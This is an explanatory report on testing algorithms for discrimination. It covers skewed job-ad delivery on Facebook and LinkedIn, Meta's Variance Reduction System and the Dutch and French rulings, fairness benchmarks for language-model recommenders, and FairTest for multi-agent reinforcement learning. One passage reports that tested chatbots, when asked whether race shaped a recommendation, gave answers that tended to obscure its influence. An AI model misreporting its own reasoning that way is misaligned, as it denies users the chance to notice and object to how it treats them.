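In February 2021, each pair ran on both platforms with three audiences, which made nine trials per platform. Facebook delivered the two adverts in each pair to significantly different mixes of men and women in all nine of its trials. Men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart one, and women made up a larger share for the Netflix advert than for the Nvidia one.

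On LinkedIn, only one trial, for the sales jobs, was significant. Its Z-score was just above the significance threshold, and the paper gives contradictory descriptions of its direction. Nine tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so this result is weak evidence.

However, the LinkedIn samples were too small to rule out a modest skew. The gap for the delivery drivers in the table was 5.3 percentage points, but only a gap above about 6.5 points would have been significant. Inferring gender from location also makes gaps look smaller. If a proportion e of the recipients live in the wrong half of the state for their gender, the measured gap is 1 − 2e times the true one, so an error rate of 10% would shrink it by a fifth. LinkedIn also hides the location when only one or two people in a county see an advert, which left 31% to 44% of the impressions in this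 audience without a gender.

Facebook reports gender directly, so its results don't have these problems. However, it counts impressions, meaning each time an advert appears, so the same person may be counted several times, while the test assumes that observations are independent. For the sales jobs, the Facebook Z-scores were 11 or more. If every person saw the advert k times, the correct score would be smaller by a factor of √k, so k would have to exceed 30 before a score of 11 stopped being significant, which is unlikely for a $50 advert that ran for a day at most.

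These adverts used the "conversion" objective, which asks Facebook to find people who will take an action such as applying. Facebook could therefore attribute the skew to the advertiser's request. To test this, Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook trials with the "reach" objective, which asks Facebook to show the advert to as many people as possible. The gaps were smaller, but seven of the nine were still significant, so the advertiser's choice of objective can explain only part of the skew.

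### What pairing leaves open

The comparison depends on the two jobs in each pair being alike. Instacart drivers usually pick the groceries as well as deliver them, and an engineer who suits Nvidia may not suit Netflix. The 98% figure for Domino's comes from a report on its British stores, but the adverts were for jobs in North Carolina. If that figure were wrong for North Carolina, the difference in who saw the adverts would still be real, but it would be less clear that Facebook was reproducing the makeup of the existing workforce.

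Pairing controls for qualifications but not for interest. If more women than men want to work for Instacart, an algorithm that predicts clicks accurately will show women more Instacart adverts. Imana and colleagues consider this possible discrimination even when it increases engagement, because interest is not a qualification. Their argument is strongest for a woman who would have applied to Domino's but never saw the vacancy because Facebook chose her adverts partly from what it had learned from other people.

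The test also can't detect a skew that both adverts share. If Facebook showed two engineering jobs to audiences that were each 80% male, s₁ would equal s₂ and the pair would pass. This probably didn't happen on LinkedIn for the audience in the table. Women made up 52.6% of the names the researchers uploaded, and 52.7% and 53.1% of the people the two engineering adverts reached.

An outside test can show that the platform treats two adverts differently, but not which information in the model is responsible. Facebook might use gender itself, pages that women tend to follow, or past clicks on similar adverts. The transparent images showed that software analyses the picture, but not how it links a picture to a person. Finding that out would require access to the model.

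Each result also applies to only a few adverts at one time. Facebook can change its algorithm the day after a test, and repeating the test costs money. The 2021 experiments covered only three kinds of job, but they took several months to prepare and cost nearly $5,000 in adverts. The company, renamed Meta in late 2021, has since made one large change under legal pressure.

### The Variance Reduction System

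In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts and settled the case within a week. In *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under that law, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce disparities in who sees housing adverts. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts.

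Meta can measure what the outside testers could not, the mix of people available to see an advert. VRS compares each group's share of an advert's impressions with its share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received from any advertiser in the past 30 days:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

The sum covers either men and women or four racial categories. "Variance" here means the proportion of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the actual shares to match the eligible shares, not variance in the statistical sense. If the eligible shares are 50% each and men receive 90% of an advert's impressions, its variance is 40%.

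Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how VRS works and test it. Meta scores an advert in the auction as

total value = bid × predicted response rate + quality score.

While a housing advert runs, VRS repeatedly measures the advert's variance and adjusts the bid up or down for particular users to bring the shares closer together. The part of VRS that chooses the adjustments doesn't receive any user's race or gender. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

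The settlement requires 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions to have a gender variance of 10% or less, and 81% to meet the same limit for race. Guidehouse, a consultancy, checks these figures every four months. It reviews how Meta samples the audience, estimates race and calculates the results, but it relies on data from Meta and runs no adverts of its own.

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet these targets without helping many people. An advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has equal impressions for men and women. The targets also count every advert equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions, so a company could meet an 81% target with the smaller adverts alone, which received only 21%. The researchers show that the settlement would allow both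 of these things, not that Meta does either.

To test VRS, they ran each advert twice, once declared as a housing advert, which should switch VRS on, and once undeclared. They used no real housing adverts, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. Gender variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 cases.

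The test is partly circular because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS adverts. This makes those adverts look close to the target. The raw delivery shares are better evidence that VRS changes delivery. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for a hair product advert without VRS and 43–44% with it.

Adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of six trials with the hair advert, both groups compared saw it less often. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the advertiser's budget instead reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so balancing the audience didn't require this loss of reach.

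VRS also had much less effect outside housing. When the researchers declared the hair advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its audience was Black and its variance stayed above 10%. The settlement sets no targets for those categories. This comparison used one advert and measured only race, so it doesn't show whether men and women now see the same vacancies. VRS doesn't take qualifications into account, because it aims for the mix of the whole eligible audience.

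The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European regulators have dealt with job adverts directly, using tests by the campaign group Global Witness. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann explained that the group's researchers took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports results from several countries in 2022 and 2023. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher.

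Mechanics and teachers need different qualifications, which could explain these results; the American pairs were designed to rule out that explanation. The results were still enough for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. According to the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that the tests had established a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had failed to refute it.

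The complainants had to show the pattern, which they could do without access to the model or the logs. Meta, which has both, then had to explain it. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. MediaLaws reports that Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use data on gender and did not dispute that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute's rulings aren't legally binding.

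Meta has defended itself in two ways. In a statement quoted by MediaLaws, it pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender, but the tests examine who Facebook delivers the adverts to. A Facebook spokesperson had earlier addressed delivery more directly, saying when Global Witness complained to British regulators that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". This is the mechanism that Ali and colleagues measured, and the dispute is over whether predicted interest is an acceptable reason to show a vacancy mainly to one sex.

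On 10 October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination based on sex (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). A copy of the Reuters story on LexisNexis adds that the watchdog recommended measures to make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

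## Language models as recommenders: changing what the user says about themselves

People ask language models such as ChatGPT to recommend films, songs, universities and jobs, and the model may have no information about them beyond what they write. A tester can therefore send the same request twice, add the word "female" to one version, and compare the two lists, much as Themis changed a loan applicant's details. Researchers who tested Facebook from outside couldn't edit the user, so they had to change the advert instead.

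Two lists of 20 films will often differ a little for no important reason. The user may also have mentioned being a woman because she wanted the model to take it into account.

### FaiRLLM and the neutral request

*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced FaiRLLM, the first test of this kind. The neutral version of each request says only that the user is a fan of a certain singer or film director, and asks for 20 titles. The other versions add a description, such as "female" or "African", before the word "fan". The test uses 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes, including race, religion, gender and body type.

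FaiRLLM compares the women's list and the men's list with the neutral list, rather than with each other, and checks whether one is closer to it. Zhang and colleagues reason that many people prefer not to state their race or religion and so get the neutral list. If that list closely resembles the one for white users, it may serve other users less well.

Suppose a fan of Ridley Scott asks for five films, first without stating a sex and then as a woman:

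| Rank | Neutral request | "Female fan" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alien | Alien |
| 2 | Blade Runner | Thelma & Louise |
| 3 | Gladiator | Gladiator |
| 4 | The Martian | The Martian |
| 5 | Black Hawk Down | House of Gucci |

The lists share three of their seven distinct films, so their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, is 3/7, or 0.43. FaiRLLM also uses two measures that account for order. SERP* assigns five points to the first place in the second list, four to the next, and so on, then divides the shared films' points by the total. Here that is (5 + 3 + 2)/15, or 0.67. PRAG* is the fraction of film pairs in the second list that appear in the same order in the neutral list, with missing films treated as ranked last. A pair can match only if the film ranked higher in the second list is also in the neutral list. Seven of the ten pairs match,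 which gives 0.70.

The tester averages the similarity over all singers or directors for each value of the attribute. The main fairness score is the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range (SNSR):

SNSR = highest average similarity of any group − lowest average similarity of any group.

If the men's list shared four films with the neutral one, its Jaccard similarity would be 4/6, and the SNSR for this request would be 0.67 − 0.43 = 0.24. If it shared three, as the women's list does, the SNSR would be zero, even if the men got two war films where the women got *Thelma & Louise* and *House of Gucci*. A model could give men and women entirely different lists and still get a perfect score, as long as both lists were equally similar to the neutral one.

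### What FaiRLLM found

The table shows Jaccard similarities for ChatGPT in 2023.

| Attribute | Films: lowest group | Films: highest group | Films: SNSR | Songs: SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Continent | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Religion | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Body type | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

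Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was unfair on most of the attributes. They also found that the groups whose recommendations differed most from the neutral list, such as African users, were mostly groups that face disadvantage in society.

The larger gaps for films are not due to chance in the choice of directors. Similarity lies between 0 and 1, so with 500 directors the difference between two averages has a standard error of at most about 0.032. The gap for race is more than five times that maximum. The gaps of 0.02 for songs could easily be due to chance.

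It is less clear that the gaps are due to race or nationality. Adding a body type, the attribute with the smallest gap, still replaced about six of the 20 films, while adding a race replaced seven to ten, so much of the change may come from adding any description at all. The wording may also matter, because one of the race values was "yellow", and "a yellow fan" is odd English. A control with a harmless description, such as "left-handed", would show how much of the change is unrelated to protected attributes.

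The published formula can't have produced the SERP* results, so they should be read with caution. When the request for songs included a body type, about 18 of the 20 titles matched the neutral list, so SERP* should have been above 0.7, but the paper reports 0.25.

### FairEval: newer models and personality

*FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both released in 2024, using 1,000 singers, 1,000 directors and lists of 25. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern to the older ChatGPT. For films, the SNSR was 0.12 for both race and religion, 0.05 for gender and 0.01 for body type. When the user stated a religion, only about 7 to 11 of the 25 recommended films stayed the same. For songs, the SNSR was by far the highest for religion, at 0.19.

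The results for Gemini are unreliable. The table for its film recommendations contains 48 figures identical to those Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 for ChatGPT's song recommendations. Another entry for Gemini gives a negative similarity, which is impossible. The largest gap in the paper, an SNSR of 0.44 for religion and songs measured with PRAG*, is also a Gemini result.

FairEval also adds personality to the request, because recommenders may serve extroverts better than introverts, for example. Its personality-aware fairness score (PAFS) is

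PAFS = 1 − average of |similarity for one personality − average similarity|.

Like the SNSR, PAFS depends on how evenly the lists change across personalities, not on how much they change. If three personalities have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the neutral list, PAFS is 0.93. If all three have a similarity of 0.1, PAFS is a perfect 1, although nearly every title has changed. PAFS also can't fall below 0.5, so GPT-4o's scores of 0.976 to 0.997 are less impressive than they look. The prompts may also capture personality poorly, since one that the paper calls "personality-laden" describes a "yellow male fan of BTS".

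### FACTER: how far apart is too far?

Counting shared titles treats every replacement alike. If a model replaces *Alien* with *Aliens*, the overlap falls as much as if it had chosen a romantic comedy. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2025), in *FACTER*, compare meanings instead. They convert each recommendation into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then score each recommendation by

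S = (1 − cos(ŷ, y)) + 0.7 × max |ŷ − ŷⱼ|.

Here ŷ is the embedding of the recommendation and y is the embedding of an item the user actually chose, so the first part measures error. The second part is the largest distance between ŷ and a recommendation ŷⱼ for anyone who has a very similar history but differs in a protected attribute, such as sex or age.

FACTER uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases, to decide which scores are too high. It scores a calibration set of users and, in the main experiments, sets the threshold so that 90% of them don't exceed it. A new recommendation that scores above the threshold counts as a violation. FACTER then adds an instruction to the prompt that tells the model to avoid that kind of recommendation for that kind of user.

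This sets the threshold, but only relative to what is usual for the model being tested. About a tenth of new requests would exceed the threshold even if the model were perfectly fair, and a model that stereotyped everyone would get a lenient threshold. A recommendation can also count as a violation simply because it is inaccurate.

Fayyazi and colleagues report that violations fell from 112 to 5 among 750 test cases from MovieLens, and from 198 to 18 among 1,125 from Amazon, with little loss of accuracy. However, the threshold can move during the test. The paper describes it as tightening after a violation, but the formula in the main text leaves it where it was, and the one in the appendix raises it:

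new threshold = 0.95 × old threshold + 0.05 × S.

If the threshold is 1.40 and a recommendation scores 1.80, the threshold rises to 1.42, so the next recommendation has to be slightly worse to count as a violation.

Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, rebuilt the system with the rising threshold and also counted violations against the original one. These are their averages over three runs on MovieLens with Llama 3-8B:

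| Method | Violations, moving threshold | Violations, fixed threshold | Change when attributes are switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | – | 42.7 | 0.667 |
| Prompt that asks for fairness | – | 41.0 | 0.683 |
| FACTER | 9.0 | 35.3 | 0.702 |

Most of the improvement disappears when the threshold stays fixed. On Amazon, FACTER had 3.0 violations under the moving threshold and 110.7 under the fixed one, slightly more than the 107.7 with an ordinary prompt. The last column shows how far the embeddings moved when the team changed a user's sex, age and occupation. By this measure, FACTER made the recommendations more sensitive to those attributes.

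The reproduction is inconclusive because the original paper and code left out important details. When the model could name any film, its accuracy was close to zero, far below the published figures. The team therefore also had the model rank 40 given films, which raised accuracy to a normal level. FACTER again did no better than a fixed instruction to be fair.

Fairness prompts may not help much either. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) tested three of them on job and news recommendations, using three models and 66,600 requests. A survey cites this work as evidence that such prompts can be brittle, because their effect depends on the model's reasoning ability and the complexity of the task.

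### Taste, stereotype or chance

The overlap of 3/7 doesn't show why the model recommended *Thelma & Louise* to the "female fan". The model may have made a useful guess about her taste, or it may have applied a stereotype that doesn't fit her. The list may also have changed only by chance, as it might have if she had sent the neutral request again.

Repeating one request shows how much of the change is due to chance. The tester sends the neutral request 20 times, with the settings that ordinary users get, and calculates the average overlap between those lists. If the average is 0.45, an overlap of 0.43 with the women's list is not unusual, but if it is 0.90, the word "female" has probably changed the list. To test this, the tester can also send the women's version 20 times and apply the permutation test described earlier for hiring scores, shuffling the labels "neutral" and "female" among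 the 40 lists.

Zhang and colleagues avoided random variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next word every time. This makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how much the lists vary for ordinary users. A harmless change in wording can also change which of two almost equally likely titles the model picks, which then affects the rest of the list. Repeating the same request at temperature zero won't reveal this, so the tester also needs to rephrase it. In the survey mentioned above, *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that many studies report only a single run.

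Telling useful personalisation from a stereotype requires knowing what the user likes. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, criticise FaiRLLM for treating different lists as unfair without checking the user's tastes. For 150 users from MovieLens and 150 from the music site LastFM, they gave the model ten films or songs from each user's history and asked for recommendations with and without the user's sex and age. They kept only the titles that the user later chose and measured the overlap between the two sets.

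They conclude that unfairness is lower when measured this way, but the evidence is weak. In one comparison by age, the average overlap between hits was only about 0.02, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for the full lists, so the gaps between groups were bound to be small. The overlap of hits is also the wrong measure. If the neutral list contains two films that a woman likes and the other list contains two different films she likes, the overlap is zero, although both lists serve her equally well. Counting the hits in each list would be better, because it would show whether stating an identity raises the number for some groups and lowers it for others. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* tests accuracy this way, giving four open models a user's history with and without three sensitive attributes.

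The Amazon data in the FACTER experiments offer another way to rule out useful personalisation. Amazon's reviews don't include the reviewer's sex or age, so Miró López-Feliu and colleagues assigned these at random. Random labels are unrelated to a person's taste, so changing recommendations in response to them can't improve accuracy on average.

Testers can also choose requests in which identity should make no difference. Someone who wants a charger for a particular phone needs the same charger whatever their religion. Job recommendations are a more important case. If a man and a woman list the same qualifications and ask for the best-paid jobs they could get, a difference in taste can't justify suggesting lower-paid jobs to the woman.

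### Matching the measure to the task

Ma and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and sorted the tests into four types:

| What the test compares | Typical measures | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with and without a stated identity | Jaccard, SERP*, PRAG*, SNSR | Open requests, when nobody knows what the user likes |
| How useful the lists are to different users | Hits and ranking accuracy by group | Services with records of what users watched or bought |
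| Results in a particular field | Rates of favourable results, taking qualifications into account | Jobs, education and insurance |
| How much exposure items get | Concentration of exposure, share of little-known items | Shops and platforms whose sellers or artists depend on being seen |

Under this scheme, FaiRLLM's measures suit a first check of a new chatbot because they need no user records. A film service that has viewing histories should also measure how useful its recommendations are. Neither test is enough for a job site, where the recommended jobs can match what women have clicked on before and still steer them away from better-paid work.

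### The case for using identity

The strictest standard would prohibit any use of identity. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) defines a recommender as fair to a person if the recommendations would stay the same under any other demographic label. Under that rule, a Black student who mentions her race because she wants to attend a historically Black university would have to get the same suggestions as if she had mentioned any other race.

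Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, argue that it matters how users reveal their identity. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. In some requests, the user stated their race, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black". In others, the user only hinted at it, by writing in a dialect or mentioning something associated with a racial group. The rest gave no clue. The researchers then used official statistics to measure what share of the people at each recommended place belonged to the user's racial group.

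Stating a race strongly affected the recommendations for every group except White users, which is reasonable if people state their race because they want the model to consider it. But mentioning something associated with a race also shifted the recommendations significantly, although those users hadn't asked for this. Dialect had little or no effect on the shares. A model that responds to such hints will also sometimes infer the wrong race, since people of any race can mention basketball, for example.

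The experiment also shows why a neutral list is a poor standard of fairness. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they stated their race, because the answers to neutral requests already had a similar share of White residents or students. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that reflected their own group. Removing identity from every request would remove the stereotypes but leave everyone with recommendations that match White users best. However, users don't necessarily want a high share of people from their own group, so the study measures how far the models adapt to race without measuring how much users benefit.

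Personalisation can serve users poorly even when they want it. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the study, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were home to more than half. A user who wants to live near other Black people has far more options than Llama recommended.

Kantharuban and colleagues want chatbots to say when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation, so that the user can object. The models they tested didn't do this, and when a user asked whether race had played a part, the answers tended to obscure its influence.

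A tester therefore can't rely on the model's own explanation. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) presents a test, FAIRGAP, that keeps the user's preferences fixed, changes only the identity, and compares both the lists and the model's internal representations at four depths. This can reveal that a model responds to identity even when the list stays the same, but it requires access to the model's internals.

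## Teams of learning agents: searching for unfair episodes

A language model that recommends films answers each request separately, so a tester can compare two answers directly. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses a series of actions, each of which affects what happens next. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and learn together. Training usually maximises the team's total reward, which can be high even when one member gets very little. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stands idle.

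Their tool, FairTest, searches for situations in which the agents in a trained team receive very uneven rewards. MASTest, the only earlier testing method they know of for teams of agents, looks for functional failures. FairTest is unrelated to the older *FairTest*, which Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built to find associations between an application's outputs, such as prices, and its users' protected attributes.

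### Why the test case is a whole episode

In Predator-Prey, one of the games Wang and Xie use, three predators chase one prey across a plane. At each step, a predator's reward is minus its distance from the prey. If one predator is far behind at step 10, that alone doesn't make the team unfair, because it may have started further away and may catch up. FairTest therefore runs the policy until the time limit and adds up each agent's rewards:

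xᵢ = Σ rᵢ(t), over all steps t of the episode.

Judging single steps can also produce false alarms. If two robots take turns at one charger, every turn favours one of them, though the day as a whole may be fair. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness in a series of decisions often depends on their history. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) calls fairness judged only at the current step "myopic".

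Alamdari and colleagues add that fairness often needs checking during the process as well as at the end, which FairTest doesn't do. Two robots may have had equal charging time by midnight, but if one had none until the evening, it may have stopped working at noon.

### Jain's index

To measure how evenly the agents' totals are spread, Wang and Xie use a formula from research on computer networks. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, defined it for n users who receive amounts x₁ to xₙ:

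J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²).

If 100 people share $20 equally, J is 1. If ten of them get $2 each and the rest get nothing, J is 0.10. In general, when k of n people share everything equally, J is k/n, so the lowest possible value is 1/n. The index also equals 1/(1 + V²), where V is the standard deviation of the amounts divided by their mean. Jain and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on the unit. The variance, which some earlier researchers had used, becomes 10,000 times larger when the same amounts are in cents instead of dollars.

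FairTest counts an episode as a fairness failure if J is at or below a threshold θ. Wang and Xie set θ to 0.80 for two of their games and 0.67 for the third. An index of 0.80 means the standard deviation is half the mean. Three agents score 0.67 when two share the whole reward equally and the third gets nothing.

Wang and Xie chose these values after looking at random runs of the trained policies. They wanted each threshold to mark episodes that were clearly unfair but not too common. The standard therefore depends partly on how the tested systems already behave, as with FACTER's threshold for recommendations.

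### How the search works

FairTest uses a genetic algorithm, like the search for the largest gap in waiting times, but its population consists of episodes instead of patients. Its design closely resembles that of STARLA. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduced STARLA to find episodes in which a single agent does something unsafe, such as driving into an obstacle. STARLA looks for episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault and uncertain decisions. FairTest replaces these criteria with three scores suited to teams and prefers episodes with low scores.

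**Measured fairness** is Jain's index, calculated from the rewards in an episode that has run.

**Predicted fairness** is the probability that an episode is fair, according to a random forest trained on earlier episodes. The forest uses the agents' rewards and a simplified record of the states they passed through. To simplify a state, FairTest divides each agent's Q-values (its estimates of the future reward from each action) by a chosen width and rounds up. With a width of 5, values of 11 and 14 both become 3. Two states map to the same abstract state if all the agents' rounded Q-values match.

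**Decision uncertainty** measures how close the agents were to choosing differently. FairTest converts each agent's Q-values into probabilities p for its possible actions and averages Σp² over all agents and steps. Two equally likely actions give a score of 0.5, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.98. A low score means high uncertainty, so a small disturbance might change the agents' actions and the resulting rewards.

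The algorithm creates new episodes in two ways. One is to splice existing ones. FairTest picks a random step in one episode, looks for another episode that passes through the same abstract state, and swaps everything that follows. A spliced episode may be impossible, because the agents can be in different places at two moments with the same rounded Q-values. FairTest therefore runs the spliced episodes after the search to check them.

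The other way is to perturb an episode. FairTest returns the game to a random step, multiplies the agents' positions and velocities by random factors, and lets the policy continue from there. The steps before the change stay in the episode, so the agents make a sudden jump that wouldn't happen in an undisturbed game. A failure found this way shows that the team can become unfair after a disturbance, but it is weaker evidence about the team's normal behaviour.

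FairTest works in three rounds. Each round starts with 7,500 random episodes, and by default FairTest keeps 1,500 of them to develop further. It gives priority to episodes on the Pareto front of predicted fairness and uncertainty, meaning those that no other episode beats on one score without losing on the other. Lower scores are better, so an episode that scores 0.1 and 0.2 eliminates one that scores 0.3 and 0.4, but an episode that scores 0.1 and 0.5 and one that scores 0.3 and 0.2 can both stay. If the front is too small or too large, FairTest selects episodes whose scores are far from their neighbours', to keep the population varied. It then creates three generations of new episodes and screens each generation in the same way.

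A prediction alone never counts as a failure. FairTest records one only if the measured index of an executed episode is low enough.

The predictor also does less forecasting than its name suggests, because it scores episodes that have already run. In Predator-Prey, its AUC (the chance that it rates a random fair episode above a random unfair one) was 0.997 for one of the two learning algorithms and 0.955 for the other. Without the reward information, the figures were 0.882 and 0.852. The improvement from including rewards is unsurprising, as Wang and Xie acknowledge, because Jain's index depends only on them. FairTest could therefore calculate the index directly for all 7,500 candidates in each round.

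### Results in three games

Wang and Xie tested FairTest on three game-like environments with three agents each. In the landmark game, the agents spread out to cover three landmarks. In the foraging game, they collect food on an 8 × 8 grid, and some items may need several agents to lift them. The third environment is Predator-Prey.

For each game, Wang and Xie trained one team with IQL, in which every agent learns independently, and one with QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into a value for the whole team during training. They compared FairTest with STARLA, MASTest, random testing and GMT, a tool that uses a generative model to create unfamiliar starting states. They gave each method a stated budget of 18,000 episodes per run and repeated every run ten times.

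Such a test only works if each agent has its own reward. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) used versions of the same three games in which all the agents on a team receive the same reward. With a shared reward, Jain's index would always be 1, even if one agent did very little.

The table shows the average number of fairness failures per run.

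| Game and algorithm | FairTest | GMT | Random testing | STARLA | MASTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 1,127 | 546 | 84 | 39 | 1 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 1,055 | 736 | 96 | 44 | 35 |
| Foraging, IQL | 20,592 | 6,576 | 4,702 | 2,304 | 4,323 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 19,403 | 6,369 | 4,707 | 1,555 | 4,040 |
| Predator-Prey, IQL | 4,523 | 499 | 883 | 202 | 50 |
| Predator-Prey, QMIX | 1,931 | 273 | 433 | 238 | 47 |

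FairTest found 43% to 412% more failures than the strongest baseline, with an average of 221% more. Each of its runs found more than any baseline run. However, STARLA and MASTest found fewer failures than random testing in all six rows. They were designed to find other kinds of failure, so beating them is weak evidence that FairTest's search is good.

Thousands of failures may be nearly identical, so Wang and Xie also measure how varied they are. They divide the possible states of each game into cells and define coverage as the share of cells that at least one failing episode passes through. They report that FairTest improves coverage by 23% on average, which matches a comparison with GMT, since coverage over the six rows averages 0.75 for FairTest and 0.61 for GMT. The gain comes from Predator-Prey, where FairTest covered 0.89 and 0.82 of the cells and GMT covered 0.42 and 0.34. In three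 of the other four rows, GMT covered more cells than FairTest despite finding far fewer failures.

Wang and Xie also removed parts of FairTest to see which ones mattered in Predator-Prey. With IQL, an unguided search found 908 failures, about as many as random testing. Adding the three scores raised this to 1,046, and adding the Pareto screening raised it to 4,523. With QMIX, the figures were 441, 469 and 1,931, so most of the improvement came with the screening step for both algorithms.

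The best number of episodes to keep depends on the game. Keeping 5% of the candidates instead of 20% increased the number of failures in the landmark game by 43% with IQL and 35% with QMIX. In the other games, the choice changed that number by at most 7%.

### More failures than episodes

In the foraging game with IQL, FairTest found an average of 20,592 failures, more than its budget of 18,000 episodes. The most likely explanation is that the budget excludes the random episodes at the start of each round. These total 22,500 over three rounds, and FairTest records any failures among them. If each generation also has 1,500 episodes, the rest of the search adds up to exactly 18,000. FairTest would then run 40,500 episodes in total, 2.25 times as many as the baselines.

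If the baselines had also run 40,500 episodes and kept finding failures at the same rate, FairTest would still have found about twice as many as the strongest baseline in Predator-Prey and 35% to 39% more in the foraging game. In the landmark game, GMT would have found more than FairTest, with about 1,230 failures to 1,127 for IQL and 1,656 to 1,055 for QMIX. These estimates are rough, because a longer search doesn't always keep finding failures at the same rate.

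The extra episodes might also explain part of the screening step's effect, if the version without screening didn't run them, but they can't explain most of it. At the rate of random testing, 22,500 episodes of Predator-Prey with IQL would contain about 1,100 failures, whereas adding the screening step raised the number of failures by almost 3,500.

### Testing the oracle with numbers

The rule for what counts as a failure limits how good a search can be. The table applies Jain's index, with the threshold of 0.80, to invented rewards for three predators.

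| Rewards | Largest gap | Jain's index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −20 | 18 | 0.47 | failure |
| 28, 28, 10 | 18 | 0.87 | pass |
| −0.2, −0.2, −2 | 1.8 | 0.47 | failure |
| −5, −5, −20 | 15 | 0.67 | failure |
| −5, −20, −20 | 15 | 0.82 | pass |
| −20, −20, −20 | 0 | 1.00 | pass |

The second row adds 30 points to each total in the first, which a designer could do by giving every agent one extra point per step in a 30-step chase. The agents would have no reason to behave differently, and the gaps between them would stay the same, but the failure would disappear.

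Jain and colleagues proved that adding the same positive amount to everyone's share never lowers the index, and they considered this desirable. This property makes sense for money, since an $18 gap matters less once everyone has received an extra $30, but it makes less sense for rewards in a game, where the zero point is often arbitrary.

Jain and colleagues also defined the index only for amounts of zero or more, and wrote that they were still investigating how to extend it to negative ones. In Predator-Prey, every reward is minus a distance, so the totals are negative. Squaring removes the minus signs, so −2, −2, −20 gets the same score as 2, 2, 20, even though two agents do well and one does badly in the first case, while one agent has most of the total in the second.

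This leads to odd results when more agents do badly. It counts as a failure when one predator finishes 15 points behind the other two, but not when two finish 15 points behind the third. A team that stays very close to the prey can fail because of tiny differences between its members, as in the third row, while a team whose members all do equally badly gets a perfect score.

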